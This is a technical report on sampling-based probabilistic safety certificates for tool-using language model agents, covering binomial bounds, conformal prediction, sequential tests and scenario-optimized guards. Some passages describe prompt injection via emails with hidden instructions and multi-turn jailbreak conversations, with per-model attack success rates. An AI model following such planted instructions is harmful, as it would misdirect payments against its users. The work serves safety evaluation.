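# Sample-based probabilistic safety certificates for stochastic language model agents

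## What a sampled safety certificate says

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as one that opens a file or sends a message, and using each result to pick the next step. Because chance enters at many points, the same agent with the same task may finish safely in one run and do damage in another. A sampled safety certificate is a statistical statement about how often the agent does damage. Testers run the agent a finite number of times, count the bad runs and calculate an upper limit on the true frequency. They don't need to know why the agent misbehaves or have access to the model's internals, but the test runs must resemble, in a precise statistical sense, the runs the certificate is meant to cover.

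Suppose an office assistant can read its user's email and pay invoices from the company account. Its developers run it 3,000 times in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the office software in which no real money moves, and see no unsafe payment. They can conclude that the rate of unsafe payments is probably below some small number, but not that it is zero. If the assistant made an unsafe payment in one run out of 10,000, a test of this size would still find none about three times in four. To make their conclusion precise, the developers have to specify the number and what "probably" means.

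### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses these probabilities to draw one. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most probable token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory every run is identical.

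In practice, runs differ anyway. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents built on three models, with each configuration run ten times over the same 500 software repair tasks. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs with identical settings, and temperature 0 did not remove the variation. Floating-point rounding and the way servers batch requests can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the agent's tools add more variation. An early difference then affects the rest of the run, because the model conditions each token on all the previous ones. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, an agent produced the same 93 tokens twice and diverged at the 94th. One run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole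 directory and fixed the bug.

Such reversals are common. For one of the weaker agents, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that at least one of five attempts at a task succeeds 52.9% of the time, and all five succeed 15.5% of the time. So in about 37% of cases, the agent both succeeds and fails at the same task within five tries. For a stronger agent, the figure was still 27%.

Other randomness comes from outside the model. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark of agents on personal computers, lists the order of search results, as well as hosted services whose internal settings the customer cannot see. Users, real or simulated, also vary. Testers can remove some of this variation. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used simulated email, calendar and contact tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any remaining variation came from the model. This works well for studying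 the model, but a safety test designed this way could miss failures that developers would want to catch, such as a payment service that times out and prompts a second payment.

Together, these sources define a probability distribution over complete runs. An episode is one run of the agent on one task, from first input to stop, and is a single draw from this distribution. Once each episode is labeled safe or unsafe, the labels behave like flips of a biased coin with one unknown number, the probability p that a new episode is unsafe. This p is called the unsafe rate, and it can be bounded without writing down the full distribution, which nobody can do. Methods that bound p without assuming anything about the shape of the underlying distribution are called distribution-free.

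### The parts of a certificate

A certificate is a claim that the unsafe rate under a named distribution is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. It has five parts: the distribution, the unit that testers count, the judge that labels each unit, the bound ε and the confidence.

The distribution is the process that generates episodes. For the office assistant, it includes the pool of emails and requests, the way the test software picks from that pool, the simulated user, the tools, and the exact version of the agent with its settings. Changing the model changes the distribution. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that after an update the probabilities have to come from new runs. Real office mail may also differ from the sandbox's mail, which statisticians call distribution shift, and the certificate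 does not cover this difference.

The usual unit is the whole episode, because the steps within an episode depend on each other. If 3,000 episodes contain 60,000 tool calls, those calls are not 60,000 independent observations. Bensalem and colleagues count this dependence among the main obstacles to statistical guarantees for agents. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) handles it by treating each episode as one statistical object, so that its steps may depend on each other in any way and the assumptions apply only between episodes. This seems right. Bensalem and colleagues also object that identical instructions can yield different plans, but this variation is not a problem in itself, because independent samples can differ, as coin tosses do.

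The judge is the rule, classifier or person that labels each episode. It has to see the whole run, because an agent's final answer can look fine even when an earlier step went wrong. Opoku and Banahene prove that controlling the errors visible in the final answer does not control the probability of this happening. For example, an assistant may pay a fraudster and then end with a polite note about a tidy inbox. The judge can also be noisy. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that two models' success rates had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points across repeated full runs, and 0.95 and 0.79 when only the language model judge was rerun on fixed transcripts. Noise that large would swamp a claimed unsafe rate of 0.1%. Payments can at least be checked mechanically against a list of invoices that the user has approved.

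*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) tests whether agents keep choosing suitable tools when outsiders add misleading ones to the catalogue. Its certificates have the same parts as a safety certificate, except that they put an upper bound on the success rate instead of the failure rate, to show that an agent is fragile.

| Part | Office assistant | Tool-selection test of Yeon and colleagues |
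|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Requests and emails drawn at random from a declared pool; one fixed agent version | User requests, plus sequences of misleading tools written by a language model |
| Unit | One episode | One run of ten selection rounds |
| Judge | Comparison of every payment with the approved invoices | Rule-based matching plus a language model's verdict |
| Bound | Unsafe rate at most 0.1% | Success rate at most about 20% in the hardest settings |
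| Confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Sample | 3,000 episodes | 1,000 runs |

In both columns, a single bad step makes the whole unit count as a failure. Yeon and colleagues defend that choice for actions that nobody can undo, such as payments. Their 20% figure also depends heavily on the distribution. The program that generates the misleading tools adapts each round to the agent's previous choice, to concentrate on sequences likely to expose a weakness. The result is sound for agents under that pressure, but it would be a poor estimate of how often they pick the wrong tool in ordinary use.

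### Two different probabilities

The numbers ε and δ are both small probabilities, and it is easy to run them together. They refer to different repetitions.

ε is about episodes. If the office runs its assistant 10,000 times a month, an unsafe rate of 0.1% means about ten unsafe payments a month. δ is about tests. Suppose the assistant's true unsafe rate is just over 0.1%, so that a certificate with ε = 0.1% would be false. A test of 3,000 episodes will turn up at least one unsafe payment about 95 times in 100. In the other five the test comes back clean, and the developers sign a false certificate in good faith. Those five in 100 are δ.

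Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, keep the two apart by nesting them. Simplified, their guarantee has the form

Pr over the data [ Pr(the agent does irreversible harm during a task) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability concerns the agent's future behaviour, while the outer one concerns which episodes the developers happened to collect. For a given sample, higher confidence requires a looser bound, so the same 3,000 clean episodes support ε = 0.1% at 95% confidence or about 0.15% at 99%. No finite sample can bring δ to zero while keeping ε below 1. The 95% describes the procedure, which yields a true bound in at least 95 of every 100 tests. It is not the probability that this particular assistant's failure rate is below 0.1%, which would depend on an assumption, made before the test, about how safe such assistants tend to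 be.

### Independent and exchangeable episodes

The figures above depend on episodes being independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution and the outcome of one carries no information about the next. Testers have to set up the episodes to meet these conditions. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies in simulation, resets the simulator to a new random state before every episode so that nothing carries over. In the office sandbox, testers would have to restore the mailbox, the account balance and any notes the assistant keeps for itself before each episode.

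Exchangeability is a weaker condition. Episodes are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, and so are some dependent ones. Suppose the model's provider tosses a coin to decide which of two versions handles the developers' entire test. Version A never makes an unsafe payment, and version B makes one in 2% of episodes. Before the toss, each episode has a 1% chance of being unsafe, and every ordering of the same results is equally likely, so the episodes are exchangeable. They are not independent, because one unsafe payment shows that version B is running and raises the chance for the next episode to 2%.

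The difference greatly affects what a clean test means. If episodes were independent with an unsafe rate of 1%, the chance of 3,000 clean ones would be less than one in a trillion, but with the coin toss it is one in two. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a more everyday source of exchangeable data, sampling without replacement from a finite set. A test team does this when it works through a shuffled archive of old emails.

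### Marginal and calibration-conditional guarantees

Some methods assume only exchangeability, but they give a weaker kind of guarantee. The best known, conformal prediction, takes a calibration set of n labelled examples, each with a numerical score, sorts the scores and places a threshold near the high end. If a new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking (ties aside), so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most α, a level chosen in advance.

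That probability averages over both the new example and the calibration set, so the guarantee is marginal. A developer calibrates only once, and for that particular calibration set the true error rate may be higher or lower than α. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate how much coverage varies between calibration sets for i.i.d. data. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 10%, the target coverage is 90%, and the coverage a developer gets is typically between 88% and 92%. This realised coverage follows a beta distribution, and the marginal guarantee, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) puts it, "constrains only its expectation".

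A variation of two percentage points around 90% is harmless in many applications, but variation looks worse for rare events. By the same formula, with 3,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1%, about 42 developers in 100 would draw a calibration set that gives a true error rate above 0.1%, even though the average over calibration sets is 0.1%.

A calibration-conditional guarantee fixes this by reintroducing δ. With confidence 1 − δ, the bound holds for the one calibration set that the developer drew. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is enough to run the conformal method at a somewhat stricter level, with a correction that shrinks like 1/√n. This guarantee requires i.i.d. data. If the data are only exchangeable, the calibration scores may not converge to their true distribution however many there are, just as 3,000 episodes on version A provide no information about version B.

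This report uses "certificate" to mean a calibration-conditional guarantee with both ε and δ, but the literature uses the word for other kinds too. Baheri and Wei attach a confidence level to the draw of their data, Opoku and Banahene bound an average, and *SafeCommit* (2026), which certifies individual agent actions, has an α but no δ. It is therefore worth checking which kind of guarantee an agent's safety figure refers to.

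### Benchmark scores and red-teaming

Most published evidence about agent safety comes in other forms. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed list of test cases that an agent handles correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of 2,000 cases on which none of 16 popular but now older agents scored above 60%. Such a score is useful for comparing agents, but it is hard to turn into a failure rate for any particular office. The benchmark's designers chose the cases to probe known hazards, so the share of fraudulent invoices on their list is unrelated to the share in anyone's inbox. The score also usually comes without a margin of error. Drawing the cases at random from a declared pool and computing an upper limit on the failure rate would make the result a certificate for that pool.

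In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail. Suppose that after two days a red team finds an email with hidden instructions that gets the office assistant to pay a false invoice. The discovery proves that the failure exists, which 3,000 random episodes did not reveal, and shows the developers what to fix. It doesn't measure the unsafe rate, because the email might work every time or one time in fifty, and might arrive daily or never. A red team that finds nothing doesn't establish a bound either, because its attempts are not drawn from a stated distribution. The finding and the certificate can both be correct, since an email that works every time but hardly ever arrives is compatible with an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%.

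Yeon and colleagues write that individual failure cases and point estimates "cannot distinguish a system that fails rarely from one that fails often". This is fair for individual failure cases but slightly overstated for point estimates. A failure rate measured on a large random sample does distinguish the two systems, although the estimate alone doesn't show how far off it might be.

### Origins of the methods

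Clopper and Pearson published the exact limits for a binomial proportion in 1934. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, Vovk, Gammerman, Saunders and Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999. In the 2000s, Calafiore and Campi introduced the scenario approach, which treats each sampled case as a constraint on a design. Researchers brought these methods to agent safety in 2025 and 2026. Related work on language models includes *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers harmful text, and *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which covers filters that screen for attacks.

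Surveys of this field go out of date quickly. Dantas and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026 and concluded that no system gave formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task, and that runtime monitors guaranteed safety only over single steps or short horizons. In October, Baheri and Wei published a bound on the risk of irreversible harm over a complete task of limited length. The bound holds if a handful of yes-or-no facts chosen by engineers captures everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next.

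## Bounding an agent's unsafe rate by repeated trials

The office assistant's bound of 0.1% after 3,000 clean episodes comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability that any given number of n independent episodes are unsafe.

### Clean records

If the agent's unsafe rate is p, one episode is safe with probability 1 − p, and n independent episodes are all safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Testers who see one look for the value of p at which its probability has fallen to δ. Solving (1 − p)^n = δ gives the upper limit

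ε = 1 − δ^(1/n).

A clean record, meaning n trials with no unsafe behavior, certifies that the agent's unsafe rate p is at most ε. The certificate is false only if p exceeds ε, and in that case the probability of a clean record was below δ. For n = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.0998%.

For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so the limit is roughly ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, which gives the "rule of three": after n trials with no unsafe outcome, the unsafe rate is at most about 3/n. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many trials, while lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many.

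The usual confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does not work when no failures are observed, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval contains only zero. *CORE-RL* rejects such normal approximations because their true coverage falls well short of the stated level when the rate is near 0 or 1.

### Records with a few failures

Clopper and Pearson's limit extends the same reasoning to k unsafe episodes. The upper limit ε is the rate at which k or fewer unsafe episodes would have probability δ:

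Σ C(n, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(n−j) = δ, summing over j from 0 to k.

With k = 0, only the term (1 − ε)^n remains, which is the clean-record formula. For larger k, software computes ε as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The confidence is at least 1 − δ for every n and every p, and usually a little higher because failures come in whole numbers. The method also gives a lower limit, which is usually zero when harmful outputs are rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes this as a weakness, but a safety certificate needs only the upper limit.

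The table gives the number of episodes that certify each bound at 95% confidence. The columns with failures are rounded.

| Bound ε | No unsafe episodes | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 473 | 773 | 1,690 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,740 | 7,750 | 17,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 47,400 | 77,500 | 170,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 474,000 | 775,000 | 1.7 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3 million | 4.7 million | 7.8 million | 17 million |

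If the office assistant makes one unsafe payment in its 3,000 episodes, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.16%. Three unsafe payments raise it to 0.26%.

The shortest test often rejects agents that meet the limit. Suppose the assistant's true rate is 0.02%, one-fifth of the 0.1% limit its developers want to certify. It has only a 55% chance of passing a test of 2,995 episodes that tolerates no failures. Its chance rises to 75% with 4,742 episodes and one tolerated failure, and to 93% with 7,752 episodes and three. All three plans have the same 5% risk of certifying an agent just over the limit. Developers who expect an occasional failure should choose a longer test before testing begins.

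### The fewest episodes that can support a certificate

No cleverer analysis can reduce the first column of the table. Take any test that certifies p ≤ ε after seeing n safe episodes and no unsafe ones. For an agent whose rate is barely above ε, the certificate is false, and the agent produces this record with probability very close to (1 − ε)^n. If the test is to issue false certificates with probability at most δ, it needs (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, and therefore

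n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε.

Reading safe transcripts more closely doesn't tighten the bound on an agent's unsafe rate unless the testers assume something about the transcripts. For example, one agent might be perfectly safe, while a second behaves identically except that it does something terrible in a random fraction p of episodes. If the second agent produces n safe episodes, they have the same distribution as n episodes from the first, so testers can't use them to tell the agents apart. Methods that need fewer episodes add an assumption, such as one about how near misses relate to accidents.

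Deciding during testing when to stop does not save episodes either, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper mostly concerns tests that start an agent from prepared milestones inside a long task, but its lower bound includes a single attempt at a single step as a special case. Let N be the number of episodes before certification when the agent never fails, where N may depend on the evaluator's own random choices. An agent with unsafe rate p completes N episodes without failing with probability (1 − p)^N. The average of this probability over N must not exceed δ for any p above ε. Because (1 − p)^N is a convex function of N, the average N must satisfy the same inequality as a fixed n.

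### Looking at the results before the test ends

The Clopper-Pearson limit assumes that the testers fixed n in advance. Suppose the office team plans 2,995 episodes, sees one unsafe payment and consults the table. It runs 1,747 more episodes, finds no further failures, and certifies an unsafe rate of at most 0.1% based on one failure in 4,742. Either test alone would have been valid, but using both gives a bad agent two chances to pass, so an agent just over the 0.1% limit is certified 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the team allows itself another extension, to 6,294 episodes with two failures, this rises to 9.4%. If the team could keep extending the test indefinitely, an agent just over the limit would almost certainly pass eventually.

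The appendix of *CORE-RL* lists the sample sizes needed to certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence: 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two. It then recommends adding episodes only while early results leave certification feasible. Testers who started with 45 episodes and extended to 77 and then 105 as failures occurred would raise their risk of a false certificate from 10% to nearly 18%.

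The remedy is a guarantee that holds at every sample size at once. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability 1 − δ, all contain the true rate. One way to build such a sequence is to divide δ among the looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tests claims about the inner workings of models, allots δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) to the look after n trials. Since the sum of 1/n² is π²/6, the allotments add up to δ. Its intervals extend √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)) on either side of the observed rate. This width does not shrink when the rate is small, so the method is poorly suited to rare events. Certifying an unsafe rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence would take about 19 million clean episodes.

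A betting test does far better. The testers start with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bet against the hypothesis that the unsafe rate p is at least ε. After each episode they multiply their wealth by

1 + λ(ε − X),

where X is 1 if the episode was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1/(1 − ε). If the hypothesis is true, the average factor is 1 + λ(ε − p), which is at most 1, so wealth does not grow on average. A theorem of Ville's then limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. The testers may look after every episode and certify as soon as their wealth reaches 20, which corresponds to 95% confidence.

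Suppose the office team wants to certify an unsafe rate of 0.1% and hopes the true rate is about 0.01%. A suitable bet multiplies wealth by about 1.0009 after each safe episode and by 0.1 after each unsafe one. If there are no failures, wealth reaches 20 after 3,327 episodes, 11% more than the fixed test requires. With one failure it takes 5,885 episodes, and each further failure adds about 2,560. But the team can continue after a failure, or stop at any point, without invalidating the test. With the largest permitted bet, a run without failures needs only 2,995 episodes, but a single failure permanently reduces wealth to zero.

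The factors 1.0009 and 0.1 are the ratios of each outcome's probability at an unsafe rate of 0.01% to its probability at 0.1%. Multiplying such ratios until their product crosses a threshold is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that a betting test of this kind matches Wald's test exactly when the bet is optimal. It applies the betting test to the reliability of systems made of several agents and reports a measured false-certificate rate of at most 4.71% across all permitted bet sizes. This version constrains only the expected outcome of each trial given the earlier ones, so the trials need not be independent.

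Testers may also want to stop early when an agent is clearly unsafe. The procedure in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) certifies when the upper limit falls to ε, rejects when the lower limit rises above ε, and otherwise draws another sample.

Developers have to restart the test with a wealth of 1 after any change to the agent, including a fix for the bug behind an unsafe payment. Repeated fixing also creates a selection problem. If ten successive versions are all slightly over the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Dividing δ by the number of versions, known as a Bonferroni correction, restores the overall guarantee.

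### Red-team suites

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the clean-record formula to public sets of test prompts. For each set size, the table shows how often a model with a true harmful-answer rate of 1 in 1,000 would give no harmful answers, and the upper limit on the harmful-answer rate that such a clean result supports. The HarmBench row and the limits for the three smallest sets were calculated with the same formulas.

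| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean result at a true rate of 0.001 | 95% upper limit after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 77.9% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 73.1% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 12.2% | 0.14% |

Zero harms in 520 prompts put the upper limit on the rate at one in 174, and zero in 2,100 put it at one in 701. If the true rate were one in 1,000, even the largest suite would produce no harms about one time in eight. These figures compare the suites only by size, because XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The limits also require the prompts to be independent draws from some larger pool, but the designers picked or wrote them for a purpose.

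Seven of the eight suites in Kaur's analysis are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, which takes 299 clean prompts. None is close to the 29,956 needed to rule out a rate of 0.01%. A clean run of 520 prompts therefore seems to be good evidence against a common failure but almost no evidence against a rare one.

Showing that a new model is safer than an old one is even harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the unsafe rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model. A run of 520 prompts with no unsafe outcomes is 0.77 times as likely at a true rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

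### Conversations and control policies

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of hand-picked prompts in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* by first specifying a distribution. Their method, C3LLM, covers conversations in which a user approaches a dangerous request through a series of milder ones. They took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 chemical or biological and 40 on cybercrime. For each goal, they had language models write related but less harmful questions and kept 100. They then linked pairs with similar but not nearly identical meanings to form a graph on which a computer can take random walks.

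They sampled question sequences in four ways:

- **Random questions:** the program ignores the links, and adds a jailbreak (text meant to defeat the model's safeguards) to each question with probability 0.2.
- **Linked path:** each question is a neighbour of the one before.
- **Path to a target:** the same, except that the last question must be close to the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive:** the program tends to move toward the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses.

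In the adaptive conversations, each question depends on earlier answers, but the binomial calculation still applies because every conversation starts afresh and counts as one trial. A conversation fails if GPT-4o judges that any answer reveals the harmful information. For each goal and sampling method, Wang and colleagues drew 50 sequences and computed a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. The table gives the medians of these intervals across the cybercrime goals for four of the six models.

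| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 54–81% |
| Mistral-Large | 65–89% | 57–83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 20–47% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–7% |

The choice of distribution changes the result a great deal, and the direction of the change depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1 did worse against random questions with jailbreaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 did worse against the adaptive program. A bound for one kind of attacker therefore can't be used in place of a bound for another.

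The sample size suits the paper's main purpose, which is to show that some models are dangerous, because 50 conversations can be enough to put a lower limit of 72% on the unsafe rate. Fifty is a very small sample for showing safety, since even a model that never fails gets an upper limit of 7.1%, which is Nova Premier's figure in the table. Each 95% interval also applies to only one goal and one sampling method, so as many as eight of a model's 160 cybercrime intervals could be expected to miss the true rate. The median interval is a summary and has no 95% guarantee of its own.

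*CORE-RL* tests policies that control simulated robots, where episodes are easy to run in large numbers, and uses 10,000 episodes for every combination of policy and noise setting. An episode fails if the robot misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, so a policy can't look safe by stopping early. Most of the tests covered nine noise settings per policy and split a total δ of 10% equally among them.

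One policy for a walking robot failed in 81 of 10,000 episodes, giving an upper limit of 1.04%, and passed against a threshold of 5%. A policy for a simulated car failed in 460 episodes and did not pass, because its upper limit was 5.1% even though its observed rate was 4.6%. Certifying a policy takes more episodes when its failure rate is close to the threshold. At 90% confidence, without correction for multiple settings, 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify 5%, but a policy with 100 failures needs 2,275 episodes.

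### Repeated runs of the same task

Running each test case several times samples the agent's randomness, but it adds no new draws from the pool of cases. Suppose the office team picks 300 emails at random and runs the assistant ten times on each, for 3,000 episodes in total, and that one email in 200 contains a trick that fools the assistant every time. The assistant's unsafe rate is then 0.5%. There is a 22% chance that none of the 300 emails contains the trick, in which case all 3,000 episodes are clean. A team that counted those episodes as independent would certify an upper bound of 0.1%, a fifth of the true rate.

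Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the general formula. Let M be the number of tasks drawn at random, N the number of runs of each, and ρ a task's own success probability, which varies from task to task. The variance of the overall success rate is

Var(ρ)/M + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/(NM).

More runs per task shrink only the second term. The first term reflects uncertainty about untested tasks, which only testing more tasks can reduce. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 0.073, while treating all 400 runs as independent gave 0.025.

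The intraclass correlation, r, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes it as a measure of agents' consistency. Running each task N times inflates the variance of the estimate by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)r compared with the same number of independent episodes. In the email example, r is 1 because the assistant either always or never fails on a given email, so the team learns no more from ten runs of an email than from one. Prompts written from a common template inflate the variance in the same way. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, a suite provides as much information as a set of independent prompts about 29% of its size.

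The simplest fix is to draw a new email for every episode. Each episode is then an independent draw from the whole process, including the email, so the binomial bounds apply directly. For a fixed number of episodes, this also gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate. If the repeated runs already exist, the team can count an email as unsafe when any of its ten runs was unsafe. If none of 300 emails is unsafe, the upper bound is about 1%, which also holds for the unsafe rate of single runs. Putting a reduced sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula is not valid, because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials.

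Repeated runs help determine how a model responds to particular prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled answers to harmful requests from Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. A single answer agreed with the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts, and using three answers raised the agreement to 95%. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt. This is sensible for sorting prompts into those the model refuses and those it answers, but it doesn't increase the number of prompts in the sample.

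Published figures often leave unclear what unit was counted. Kaur examines the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. The card reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Counting prompts gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

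### From a rate to a number of events

Multiplying the unsafe rate by the number of episodes gives the expected number of unsafe events. A rate of 10⁻⁴ per episode gives an expected 100 unsafe events in a million episodes.

By the rule of three, after n clean test episodes, the expected number of unsafe events in V further episodes is at most about 3V/n, with 95% confidence. To certify that a million episodes will produce fewer than one unsafe payment on average, the developers need about three million clean test episodes. An average of one still leaves a substantial chance of at least one unsafe payment. If the developers want a 95% chance of none in the million episodes, the rate must be below about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and they need about 58 million clean test episodes to certify that.

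The expected number of events depends only on the average rate, so it remains correct when events come in clusters. The calculated chance of having no events does not remain correct, because that chance also depends on how the events cluster. For example, if a fraudster sends the same effective email to every customer on one day, a year's worth of unsafe payments could happen that day.

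## Scenario optimization for setting a guard

The binomial limits apply to an agent that its developers finalized before the test. But developers often add a guard, a component that blocks, defers or escalates actions the agent proposes, and adjust it until it would have stopped every unsafe action in the test episodes. Those episodes are then no longer a fair test of the guard, because the developers chose its settings to do well on them.

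Developers tune agent guards by trial. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a guard that executes, asks about or refuses each action, has a threshold that operators set by hand and may need to adjust for each new setting. *NEXUS* (2026) picks two thresholds by searching a grid. On its test data, the thresholds did not affect the share of unsafe plans caught, because fixed rules caught them whatever the thresholds were, but another guard might depend heavily on its thresholds.

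The simplest remedy is to tune the guard on one batch of episodes and test it on a fresh one. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) points out that episodes held out for testing can't be used for tuning, and that using more episodes for tuning loosens the final bound because fewer are left for testing. Scenario optimization uses all the episodes for both purposes but needs a larger sample to compensate.

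### The scenario program

Suppose a new version of the office assistant makes an unsafe payment in about 5% of episodes. Its developers build a guard that checks each payment before it goes out. Three monitors score the payment from 0 to 1 for how unusual the amount is, how new the payee is, and how much the email looks like an attempt to plant hidden instructions. The guard multiplies the scores by weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, adds the results, and flags the payment if the total reaches 1.

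The developers run n episodes without the guard and record the scores. They then choose the weights by solving

minimise c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃
subject to w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ ≥ 1 for every sampled unsafe episode,

with no negative weights. Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores of the episode's first unsafe payment, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the average scores of harmless payments. A low cost therefore tends to mean few false alarms. The averages have to come from separate data. If the developers computed them from the same n episodes, every episode would influence the weights, and the bound below would not apply.

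This is a scenario program, which minimises an objective subject to one constraint per sampled case, or scenario. Safe episodes impose no restriction but still count toward n. The program has a solution only if every unsafe payment gets a positive score from at least one monitor. If several sets of weights reach the same minimum, a rule fixed in advance has to pick one.

A support constraint is one whose removal would change the solution. The guard's program is convex, so if two sets of weights satisfy all the constraints, any mixture of the two does too. A convex program with d decision variables has at most d support constraints. The guard has three weights, so at most three of the sampled episodes are support constraints, no matter how many episodes the developers ran.

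### The Campi-Garatti bound

Let V be the violation probability, the chance that a new episode breaks its constraint. In 2008, Campi and Garatti proved that for a convex program with d decision variables and n independent cases,

Pr(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i), summing over i from 0 to d − 1.

The right-hand side is the Clopper-Pearson formula for d − 1 failures. Tuning three weights on a set of episodes so that the guard misses no unsafe ones therefore supports the same bound as testing a fixed guard and seeing two failures. With d = 1, the right-hand side is the formula for zero failures.

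Ignoring the tuning can make a certificate much less reliable. For a guard fixed in advance, 299 episodes without a miss certify a violation probability of at most 1% at 95% confidence. If the developers tuned three weights on those same episodes, the chance of a false certificate could be as high as 42%.

A symmetry argument explains why the number of support constraints matters. Suppose we draw n + 1 episodes, set one aside at random and solve the program on the rest. The resulting weights can miss the episode set aside only if it would have been a support constraint in the program with all n + 1. At most d episodes are support constraints in that program, so the violation probability is at most d/(n + 1) on average. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) derives this average from the full bound and shows that a basic form of conformal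 prediction is a scenario program with one variable.

The proof of the full bound starts with a program that always has exactly d support constraints. A set of d of the n episodes is the support set if the solution based on it alone satisfies the other n − d constraints. If that solution has violation probability v, this happens with probability (1 − v)^(n−d). Exactly one of the C(n, d) possible sets is the support set, and each is equally likely to be, so the average of (1 − v)^(n−d) must equal 1/C(n, d). The only distribution of v that satisfies this for every n is Pr(v ≤ x) = x^d. Adding up, over all the sets, the probability that a set is the support set and its solution has v above ε gives exactly the Campi-Garatti sum. The sum is still an upper bound for convex programs that sometimes have fewer support constraints.

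### Sample sizes and discarded cases

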